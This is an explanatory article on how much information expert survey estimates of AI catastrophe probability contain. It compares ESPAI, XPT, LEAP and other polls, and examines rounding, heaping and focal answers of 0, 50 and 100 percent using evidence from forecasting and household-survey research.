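# How Much Information Expert Survey Estimates of AI Catastrophe Probability Contain

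## What have experts been asked about AI catastrophe, and what did they answer?

Since 2016, several research groups have asked experts to estimate, as a percentage, how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Most respondents are AI researchers, and the others study large-scale risks or have a record of accurate forecasting. The best-known study is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run four times among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its most quoted result is the researchers' median estimate of a 5 percent chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly for humanity.

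That figure reached a wide audience in January 2024, after the results of the 2023 wave appeared as a preprint. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left open what the 5 percent is information about, and there are three possibilities.

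An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could describe the belief of the person who gives it. In September 2026, for instance, CBS News reported the view of one senior researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such an estimate misleads if the person does not really hold the belief it expresses, as when someone writes "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

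A survey figure can also describe how views are spread across AI researchers and where the middle lies. This use has different sources of error. People who reply to the survey may think differently from those who don't, and a single summary number can be the same whether researchers agree on 5 percent or are split between almost zero and 50 percent.

Most readers of the headline presumably want to know how large the risk is. Candid answers from a perfectly representative sample would show what the field thinks, but they could still be far from the truth because the researchers might all share the same mistake. Adding respondents would not fix this. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make a similar point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the survey published in October 2025. They explain that the uncertainty band around the average forecast for human-level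 AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because the predictions had converged.

### Terms for reading the results

A probability in these surveys is a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat the century and count how often catastrophe occurs. A respondent who answers 5 percent is about as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. The same belief can be written as "1 in 20", a form that is often easier to grasp for very small probabilities. For example, 0.38 percent is roughly 1 in 263.

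The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84 percent. The median is 5, but the mean is 20 because one very worried person pulls it up. If that person had answered 34 instead, the mean would be 10 and the median would still be 5. The median is also called the 50th percentile, because half of respondents gave answers at or below it, and three quarters gave answers at or below the 75th percentile.

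### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts recruits by publication record. For its first two waves, in 2016 and 2022, it approached researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote individually to everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods puts the response rate at 15 percent. The organisation paid respondents $50, sent many reminders, and kept the invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, compared with 738 in the summer of 2022.

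AI Impacts put most of the questions to only part of the sample, chosen at random. This kept the survey short and let AI Impacts try different wordings of a question on comparable groups. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a normal question answered it, according to AI Impacts. But the design has caused some confusion, because readers who see that only a quarter of respondents answered a question may assume the rest refused.

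The survey put one question about catastrophe to all respondents, and the headline figure of 5 percent is based largely on their answers. The question asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 percent among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between are good overall, "more or less neutral" and bad overall.

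In 2023, 2,704 people answered. The median probability they gave for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Grace and colleagues report that 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent and 38 percent gave at least 10, so about 42 percent gave less than 5 percent and about 20 percent gave from 5 up to 10. The median falls in that fairly small middle group, between a large group of less worried researchers and a large group of more worried ones.

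Respondents could be optimistic overall and still give a high probability of catastrophe. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and nearly half of them gave a 5 percent or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. Almost two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The question's wording limits what we can learn about extinction from the answers. It has no deadline, and it is conditional on such machines existing, so researchers who doubt they ever will must set that doubt aside. It also gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, which makes it broader than the headline about "wiping out humanity". AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear what respondents had in mind, and notes that some of them wrote in risks other than extinction when they had the chance.

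At the end, the survey asked more directly for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", called an "extinction-level outcome" from here on. Respondents received one of three versions of the question at random, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. The most general version, which 1,321 people answered, had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

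The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. As in the example of the five people, the upper part of the distribution shifted without moving the median. A survey from outside the series, which rarely gets into the headlines, found a lower median. In 2019, midway between the first two ESPAI waves, Zhang and colleagues used the same five categories with researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent, so on the face of it, researchers in the same field were less than half as concerned.

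AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, but its results do not appear to be public. The *FAQ* lists them as coming soon. On the prediction-market site Manifold, users bet on the survey's next median in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), and in March 2026 the question's creator was still waiting for the results. The latest ESPAI figures are thus more than three years old and describe what researchers thought in autumn 2023.

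### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and improve predictions, brought together subject experts and superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters are people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, excluding similarly bad outcomes.

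Superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, gave a median of 0.38 percent, about an eighth of the AI experts' median of 3 percent. The tournament's nuclear and biological risk experts had a median of 2 percent, and its general existential risk specialists 4.75 percent. People dispute whether superforecasters or AI experts deserve more trust on a question about the year 2100.

The groups were small. Grace and colleagues, who summarise the tournament, count 88 superforecasters, 59 experts from AI, nuclear and biological risk combined, and 15 general existential-risk experts. They also give bootstrapped confidence intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the existing answers and recording how much the median varies. The 95 percent interval is 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts, a twentyfold range, and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters. These intervals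 concern the opinion of the field, and indicate how much the median might have differed with another small group of similar people. They are easily misread as bounds on the risk itself.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the most recent large effort to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths, a threshold far short of extinction.

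LEAP asked for this probability under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Under rapid progress, the estimates were 1, 5 and 10 percent, which is more than twelve times as high for 2030 and five times as high for the later dates.

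Each of these estimates assumes a particular speed of AI progress. To get an overall probability of catastrophe, a respondent must also say how likely each scenario is and weight the estimates accordingly. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that a respondent shares the median expert's estimates of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid. If this respondent gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, the overall probability by 2100 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent. With a 70 percent chance of rapid progress, it is 7.6 percent. A newspaper could accurately report 2, 4.4, 7.6 or 10 percent, provided it also stated the assumption behind the number.

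LEAP also asked about catastrophe from any cause, so its AI figures can be compared with the total risk. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 percent.

Which group appears more worried depends on the severity of the event. For a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster in LEAP gave 70 percent, the median expert 62 and the median member of the public 35. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, although they had been far less worried than AI experts in the XPT. The panels differ and are four years apart, but superforecasters being calmer in general would not explain both results. They probably expect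 serious accidents but doubt that these would grow into the end of humanity.

### Groups that select for concern

People who work on preventing such outcomes give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more.

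These figures cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their responses. The attendees were already a selected group, since people rarely make a career of a danger they consider remote. The question also did not mention AI as the cause. One respondent expected most of the extinction risk to come through events such as a nuclear war after civilisational collapse. Another put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that a future without human control need not be a bad one. Leaders of the AI safety field are plainly more worried than AI researchers at large, but it is hard to tell how much more by comparing 25 percent with 5 percent.

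An audience can select itself in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard University event on AI existential risk, with a question adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event began, the median attendee chose the 40 to 60 percent bracket, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The paper lists several possible reasons for the tenfold gap with AI researchers: a self-selected audience, a small addition to the wording, brackets in place of a free numerical answer, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The comparison cannot separate these, but the choice of audience probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

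Some surveys don't ask respondents for a probability. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent of their 327 respondents agreed. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. Such results are evidence about opinion in the field, and respondents may find these questions easier to answer sincerely. But the answers can't be converted into a probability, because one person might want to stop development at a 1 percent risk while another might continue at 20 percent.

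### The results side by side

| Survey | Population | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, general question | 2,704 authors at six AI venues | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | None | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI 2023, extinction question, most general version | 1,321 of the same authors | Extinction-level outcome from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
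| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors at two AI venues | "Extremely bad" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | None | Median 2% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
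| LEAP Wave 9, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The medians run from 0.38 to 25 percent, a factor of more than sixty, but they don't all estimate the same quantity. Only a few pairs of rows allow a clean comparison, because nearly all the others differ in several ways at once. The two XPT rows show different groups' answers about the same event and deadline, and their medians differ by a factor of about eight. The two LEAP rows show the same people's answers under different assumptions about the pace of progress, and their medians differ by a factor of five.

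The events in ESPAI's general extinction question and in LEAP only partly overlap. If AI systems took permanent control of human affairs and killed nobody, that would count in ESPAI but not in LEAP. An AI-related disaster that killed a billion people within a year, followed by a full recovery, would count only in LEAP. The XPT's event, literal extinction by 2100, is narrower than ESPAI's, so anyone with consistent beliefs should give it an equal or lower probability. An AI researcher could therefore consistently answer 3 percent to the XPT, 5 percent to ESPAI and 10 percent to LEAP's rapid scenario.

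## How strongly do the answers cluster on round numbers?

People who give a probability in a survey usually choose a round number such as 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and seldom one like 7 or 13. Survey researchers call this heaping. It matters here because the most quoted figure in the AI surveys, ESPAI's median of 5 percent, is one of these round numbers.

### Heaps in the ESPAI answers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives its headline results as shares above a threshold, but these are enough to set limits on how many people answered exactly 5 percent. Of the 2,704 respondents, 57.8 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. The median was 5 percent, so at least half of respondents answered 5 or less. These two groups add up to at least 107.8 percent, so at least 7.8 percent of respondents (211 people) were in both and answered exactly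 5. The upper limit is 20 percent (about 540 people), the share who answered at least 5 but less than 10. The true number is probably near the top of that range, because 6, 7, 8 and 9 are unusual answers.

Many answers also cluster at zero. In 2022, 25 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a 0 percent chance, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Another 48 percent answered 10 percent or more, which leaves only 27 percent of respondents with answers between 0 and 10 percent. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that 9 percent of respondents answered 50 percent or more, up from 3 percent in 2016. In the 2023 survey, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36 percent can have answered 0 for the bad ones.

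The medians of other questions are also round numbers. In 2023, the median probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. The three extinction questions had medians of 5, 10 and 5 percent. Four questions about what would follow high-level machine intelligence, such as much faster technological progress, had medians of 20, 80, 10 and 60 percent. All twelve medians are multiples of 5, but only about one in five would be if researchers spread their answers evenly over the whole-number percentages.

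Answers do not always cluster this strongly on round numbers. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the medians for the same five outcomes were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent. Three of these are not multiples of 5, including the 2 percent for extremely bad outcomes. The gap between that figure and ESPAI's 5 percent is therefore harder to interpret, because some of it may come from differences in how much respondents rounded.

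ESPAI's format probably encourages round numbers. Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes is easiest in steps of 5 or 10, and the lowest probability someone can then give catastrophe without ruling it out is 5 or 10 percent. Respondents also couldn't skip this question and continue, so a researcher with no opinion still had to enter something.

AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced open-source code for working with them. Readers can therefore count exactly how many people answered 1, 20 or 50 percent.

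### Zeros and tiny numbers in the XPT

The XPT answers are far more spread out at the low end than those in the 2022 ESPAI. The tournament's public data contain 163 answers on the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Seven of these, or about 4 percent, are exactly zero, compared with 25 percent in the ESPAI. Six of the seven came from superforecasters.

The non-zero answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to about 92 percent. Even the middle 90 percent of these ranged from roughly one in a million to 37 percent, a factor of nearly 400,000. Much of this spread comes from the superforecasters. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' answers were scattered fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

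A survey that accepted only whole percentages would have hidden most of the disagreement at the low end. The median superforecaster answered 0.38 percent, which rounds to 0, so at least half of them would have been recorded as 0. The zeros in ESPAI may cover a similar range. A researcher who thinks in whole percentages could write 0 for a risk of 1 in 300 or 1 in a billion, and the difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

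The superforecasters' median could be 0.38 even if they all gave round numbers. With 88 superforecasters, the median is the midpoint between the 44th and 45th answers. If those were 0.25 and 0.5, for example, the median would be 0.375, which rounds to 0.38.

### What a heap does to the median

If everyone in the 2023 ESPAI who answered at least 5 but less than 10 wrote exactly 5, then 42 percent of respondents were below 5, 20 percent were at 5, and 38 percent were at 10 or above. The median respondent would be in the group at 5, 8 percentage points from its lower edge and 12 from its upper edge. The median would stay at exactly 5 unless about 210 people lowered their answers below 5 or about 330 raised theirs to 10 or more.

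AI Impacts found this stability when it considered whether unworried researchers might have left the survey early. Under its most pessimistic assumptions, the true median would be at the current 47.5th percentile of answers to the general question and the 45th percentile of answers to the extinction questions. The answers at those percentiles are still 5 percent.

The stability of this median does not show that the researchers' estimates are precise. Hardly any of them could justify choosing 5 percent over 4 or 6, yet a bootstrapped confidence interval for the median would run from 5 to 5. The share answering at least 5 percent has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a resample would almost never shift that share by the 8 points needed to change the median.

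A few answers can move the median a lot when it lies near the edge of a cluster of identical answers. In 2022, 48 percent of 559 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If about a dozen more of them had answered 10 percent, the median would have doubled from 5 to 10 percent. Resampling the answers would produce a median of 10 percent roughly one time in six.

Something similar happened in 2023 with the question about humanity's inability to control future AI systems. Its median was 10 percent, twice that of the most general extinction question, although the shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more were close, at 51 percent for the control question and 47 percent for the general one. Ten of the 661 people who answered the control question could have brought its median below 10 percent by giving lower answers.

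Grace and colleagues describe these shares in one place as people who gave "at least" 10 percent and in another as people who gave more than 10 percent. The difference matters when answers cluster on round numbers, because the second description leaves out everyone who answered exactly 10 percent. Only the first description fits the control question's median of 10 percent. If 51 percent had answered more than 10 percent, the median would be above 10 percent.

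The median can drop sharply in the same way when AI Impacts breaks down the general question by experience. Among researchers with at least ten years in their current field, 51.4 percent answered 5 or more, so their median is at least 5. Among those with at least twenty years, 48 percent did, so their median is below 5. It could be 4 or 1, even though the two groups' opinions differ only slightly.

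The median can stay at 5 percent while the number of very worried researchers changes, because changes far from the middle of the distribution don't affect it. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50 percent chance tripled, but the median stayed at 5 percent. It was still 5 percent in 2023, when the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. If a tenth of respondents had moved from 10 to 5 percent, the mean would have dropped by only half a percentage point, so most of the fall must reflect fewer or lower answers further up the scale. In 2022, the 9 percent of respondents who answered 50 percent or more accounted for at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 points.

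### A rounded answer as an interval

One way to handle heaping is to treat each answer as a range. If a respondent rounds to the nearest 5, a reported 5 means a belief between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. If they round to the nearest whole percentage, it means a belief between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. In general, if a respondent rounds to the nearest multiple of u, an answer of r means a belief between r − u/2 and r + u/2, cut off at 0 and 100.

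Rounding has a large effect on some familiar results. Suppose again that everyone who answered at least 5 but less than 10 percent wrote exactly 5, and that they all rounded to the nearest 5. Some or all of them might believe the risk is slightly below 5 percent. 58 percent of researchers are said to see at least a 5 percent chance, but we could then be sure of this only for the 38 percent who answered 10 or more. The median belief could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 percent. Surveying more people would not narrow that range, because it comes from rounding.

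Some respondents state a range themselves. When Grace and colleagues cleaned the data, they kept written answers whose meaning seemed clear, and changed "<20", for instance, to 20. This turned an upper limit into a point estimate. There were probably too few such answers to affect the results, but the same thing happens unnoticed whenever someone calculates with a rounded number as if it were exact.

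Two people can both answer 5% but round to different degrees. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed inferring each person's rounding habits from their other answers. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that asks for many percentages, such as the chance of living to a certain age. Broadly, they find the finest distinctions a person makes across a set of questions and assume that the person rounds no more coarsely elsewhere in the set.

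The range that an answer of 50 percent could represent depends on the person's other answers. If they have used only 0, 50 and 100, it could mean anything from 25 to 75. If all their answers are multiples of 10, the range narrows to 45 to 55, and if some are other multiples of 5, such as 35, it narrows to 47.5 to 52.5. An answer such as 43 elsewhere suggests that they round to whole percentages, and the 50 then means 49.5 to 50.5. The method also has to allow for people who round to the nearest percentage point near 0 and 100 but to the nearest 5 points elsewhere. This matters for AI risk because many of the answers are close to 0.

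ESPAI has suitable data for this method. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would be able to do each of four tasks by fixed dates, giving three percentages per task. Two of these respondents might both answer 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, where one has otherwise given only multiples of 5, such as 20, 35 and 80, and the other has given answers including 3, 12 and 47. The method would assign the first person's 5 a range of 2.5 to 7.5 percent and the second person's a range of 4.5 to 5.5 percent.

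The other four boxes of the catastrophe question are less useful for measuring rounding, because the five numbers have to add up to 100. A respondent who enters 1 percent for extremely bad outcomes might fill the other boxes with 30, 30, 20 and 19, where the 19 looks precise but is only the remainder.

The method also assumes that people round similarly across questions. An AI researcher might distinguish carefully between a 60 and a 65 percent chance that AI will soon be able to fold laundry, but have only a vague idea of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The laundry answers would then make the catastrophe answer look more exact than it is. Manski and Molinari's ranges are therefore best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty that rounding introduces.

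A more serious problem is that some respondents may write "5 percent" just to mean "small but real". AI Impacts discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities give this answer when they mean something like 0.01 or even 0.000001 percent. Correcting for rounding would not recover those beliefs, and the range of beliefs behind a 5 percent answer would have to extend almost to zero. Answers of 0 and 50 percent raise a similar problem, since a 0 can express a refusal to take the question seriously and a 50 can mean "don't know".

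### How much one answer can carry

Bits give a rough measure of how much information is lost when answers cluster on round numbers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If respondents choose among eight values, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50, and use all of them equally often, each answer carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they used all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 equally often, each answer would carry log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

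Real answers carry less information than the maximum because some values are more popular than others. The average information per answer, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people who give each answer. In the published 2022 results, 25 percent of respondents answered zero, 27 percent answered above 0 but below 10 percent, 39 percent answered from 10 up to 50 percent, and 9 percent answered 50 percent or more. Knowing which of these four groups a respondent belongs to provides 1.85 bits on average. If eight values covered all the answers in that wave, a single answer would carry between 1.85 and 3 bits on average, less than half of what the full percentage scale allows.

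Eight is an illustrative number, and practised forecasters use more values. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, counted how many different probabilities people used in each year of a forecasting tournament. The averages for three successive years were 22, 30 and 30. Even 30 values used equally often would give only 4.9 bits.

These figures measure how well an answer distinguishes one respondent from another, not how much information it contains about AI. If everyone picked a whole percentage at random, each answer would carry 6.7 bits but no information about the risk. A coarse scale loses useful information only if respondents can make finer distinctions accurately.

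### A test of rounding in geopolitical forecasts

This can be checked directly on questions whose outcomes are known. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave probabilities for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Their forecasts also clustered on round numbers: 49 percent were multiples of 10, another 25 percent were other multiples of 5, and 19 percent were exactly 0 or 100.

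The researchers first scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They then divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. With three bins, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3 percent. The table shows how much the average error grew.

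| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

Most people's forecasts lost little accuracy when reduced to seven values, but superforecasters' forecasts lost a lot. A few questions on which superforecasters' original error was tiny inflate their average percentage loss, but their forecasts still got 10.2 percent worse on the median question. Mellers and colleagues also report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10 percent made them significantly less accurate, so the small differences between their numbers contained information.

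The results for low probabilities are the most relevant to AI catastrophe. Rounding into seven bins turns any forecast from 0 to 14 percent into about 7 percent. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in this range, rounding raised superforecasters' error by 86 percent on average. For forecasters as a whole, it raised error by 3.4 percent on average but lowered it by 0.5 percent on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the median question improved by 7.5 percent. Apparently, many ordinary forecasters had given very low numbers too readily, and moving those numbers up to 7 percent made them more accurate.

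How much information is lost when ESPAI answers cluster on round numbers depends on whether AI researchers judge small probabilities more like superforecasters or more like everyone else. Their technical education doesn't tell us which, because Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy did not predict who benefited from precision. Accuracy, training in probabilistic reasoning, effort and experience of the forecasting tournament did. ESPAI respondents completed the survey in an estimated median of 16 minutes, and only 10.3 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

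There are other reasons to doubt that the result carries over. The tournament forecasters answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from the data whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The forecasters could also revise their numbers as news came in, and they saw many questions resolve, whereas ESPAI's general question has no deadline and nobody has been scored on an answer to it.

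The experiment also began with fine-grained forecasts, which the researchers then rounded. In the AI surveys, respondents do the rounding themselves and may not have a more precise belief. Repeating the test would require hundreds of comparable questions with known outcomes. A single question would provide little evidence of whether the extra precision was useful, because the scores would be so close. If the catastrophe never happens, a forecast of 3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 7 percent gets 0.0049.

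## What does an answer of 0, 50 or 100 percent mean?

Treating a rounded answer as a range assumes that the respondent had a probability in mind and wrote down a round number close to it. That assumption is doubtful for answers of 0, 50 and 100 percent, which survey researchers call focal answers. Most of the evidence comes from household surveys, where tens of thousands of people have answered probability questions and researchers can check some of the answers against later events.

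### Focal answers in the Health and Retirement Study

The richest source is the Health and Retirement Study, which Manski and Molinari used to study rounding. The University of Michigan has interviewed older Americans for the study about every two years since 1992. Interviewers ask how likely various events are, on a scale from 0 (no chance at all) to 100 (complete certainty). In 2002, they asked people under 70 about their chance of living to 80, and asked older respondents about higher ages, up to 100.

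The 1998 wave covered more than 22,000 people and had seventeen probability questions. Lillard and Willis (2001) found in *Cognition and Wealth* that 52 percent of the answers were 0 or 100 and another 15 percent were 50, so all other percentages together made up at most a third.

The 52 percent includes many answers that people probably meant literally. Some of the questions concern events that respondents largely control, such as leaving an inheritance or working past 62, and a person with no savings can sincerely put the chance of leaving an inheritance at 0. But hardly anyone can be sure of surviving to a given age or rule it out, and 50 is the most common focal answer to questions about survival. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) collects figures from several surveys. A quarter of those asked in 1998 about living to 75 answered 50, as did 32 percent of those asked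 about double-digit inflation in the next ten years.

Some of these 50s are hard to believe. In 2002, interviewers asked people aged 85 and over about their chances of reaching 100, and 16 percent answered 50 (Hudomiet and Willis 2012, *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*).

Focal answers still contain some information. Lillard and Willis predicted each person's answers from age, sex, race and education, and found that the average focal answer rose with the prediction. Groups with better survival prospects give more 100s and fewer 0s, even if the individual answers are crude.

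### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "I don't know"

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found an odd spike in answers of 50 percent. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) traced the spike to open-ended questions, where respondents must come up with a number themselves. When people thought aloud while answering, they often used the phrase "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without intending a number. The spike disappeared when the researchers showed respondents a scale with explicit options.

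How often people answer 50 also depends on the wording and subject of the question. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found fewer 50s when they asked what share of a population would experience an event than when they asked about one person's chances. Less numerate people gave more 50s, and so did people asked about events that felt outside their control.

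If a 50 often means "I don't know", respondents should say so when asked to explain it. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether the number was a good estimate. People who had answered 50 were more likely than others to say they had no idea or nobody could know. People who gave these explanations also gave probabilities that matched their health less closely.

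The largest experiment on question format shows a smaller effect on 50s than the early work suggests. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 members of a Dutch survey panel eighteen questions, mostly about health. About 1,800 typed a number, and about as many clicked on a line running from 0 to 100. Focal answers made up 31 percent of the typed responses but only 5 percent of the clicks. However, the line recorded two decimal places, so a click aimed at 50 might register as 49.87. After rounding to whole percentages, the shares were 32 and 15 percent. The 50s accounted for 4 points of this 17-point difference and the 0s for 9, and the phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain an answer of 0.

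A visual scale also doesn't help people who have no belief to report. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite earlier comparisons in which people who would have typed 50 to mean "don't know" seemed to pick almost any number when shown a line. This removes the spike at 50, but the uninformative answers are still in the data, spread over the whole scale.

### How many 50s mean "unsure"?

In later waves of the Health and Retirement Study, interviewers asked people who had answered 50 to the survival question whether they thought living to that age and dying before it were about equally likely, or whether they were "just unsure" about the chances. Hudomiet and Willis report that about two thirds chose "just unsure".

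This probably overstates the share with no belief at all. A person can think the chances are roughly even and also be unsure of that estimate, but the follow-up made them choose one or the other.

Gouret reached a similar figure without asking people what they meant. He used a survey from 1999 to 2001 in which Americans imagined investing $1,000 in a stock fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later, and then the chance that it would be worth more than certain sums. If someone gives a range of $900 to $1,200, their answer for the chance of ending up with more than $900 should be close to 100 percent, so if they say 50, they can hardly have a clear view. By this test, at least 65 percent of the answers of 50 carried no information.

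Other round numbers made up 24 to 40 percent of the uninformative answers that Gouret identified, depending on the wave and the sample. A follow-up question asked only of people who answered 50 therefore misses many others who were guessing. In a survey on AI, some people who answered 5 or 10 percent could also be guessing.

### Checking the answers against deaths

Researchers can check answers to survival questions by seeing who later dies. Willis's *Comment*, a response to another paper on survival beliefs, used answers that 6,140 people aged about 70 and over gave in 1993. By the next interview, about two years later, 91.7 percent were still alive.

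The original question covered a much longer period than two years, so Willis converted each answer into the two-year survival chance it implied. He then fitted a straight line relating these implied chances to actual survival, with separate adjustments for people who had answered 0, 50 or 100. The survival rate of people who answered 0 was 13 percentage points higher than the line predicts for a very low answer other than 0. For people who answered 100, it was 3.8 points lower than the line predicts for an answer just below 100.

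Hudomiet and Willis take both results as evidence that these answers are not ordinary rounding. If people answered 0 because they put their chances of survival below half a percent, they should die at least as often as people who answered 1 or 2. If people rounded up to 100, they should live at least as long as people who answered 98. The results seem to show the opposite in both cases, which is what we would expect if many of the people who answered 0 or 100 had only a vague idea of their chances.

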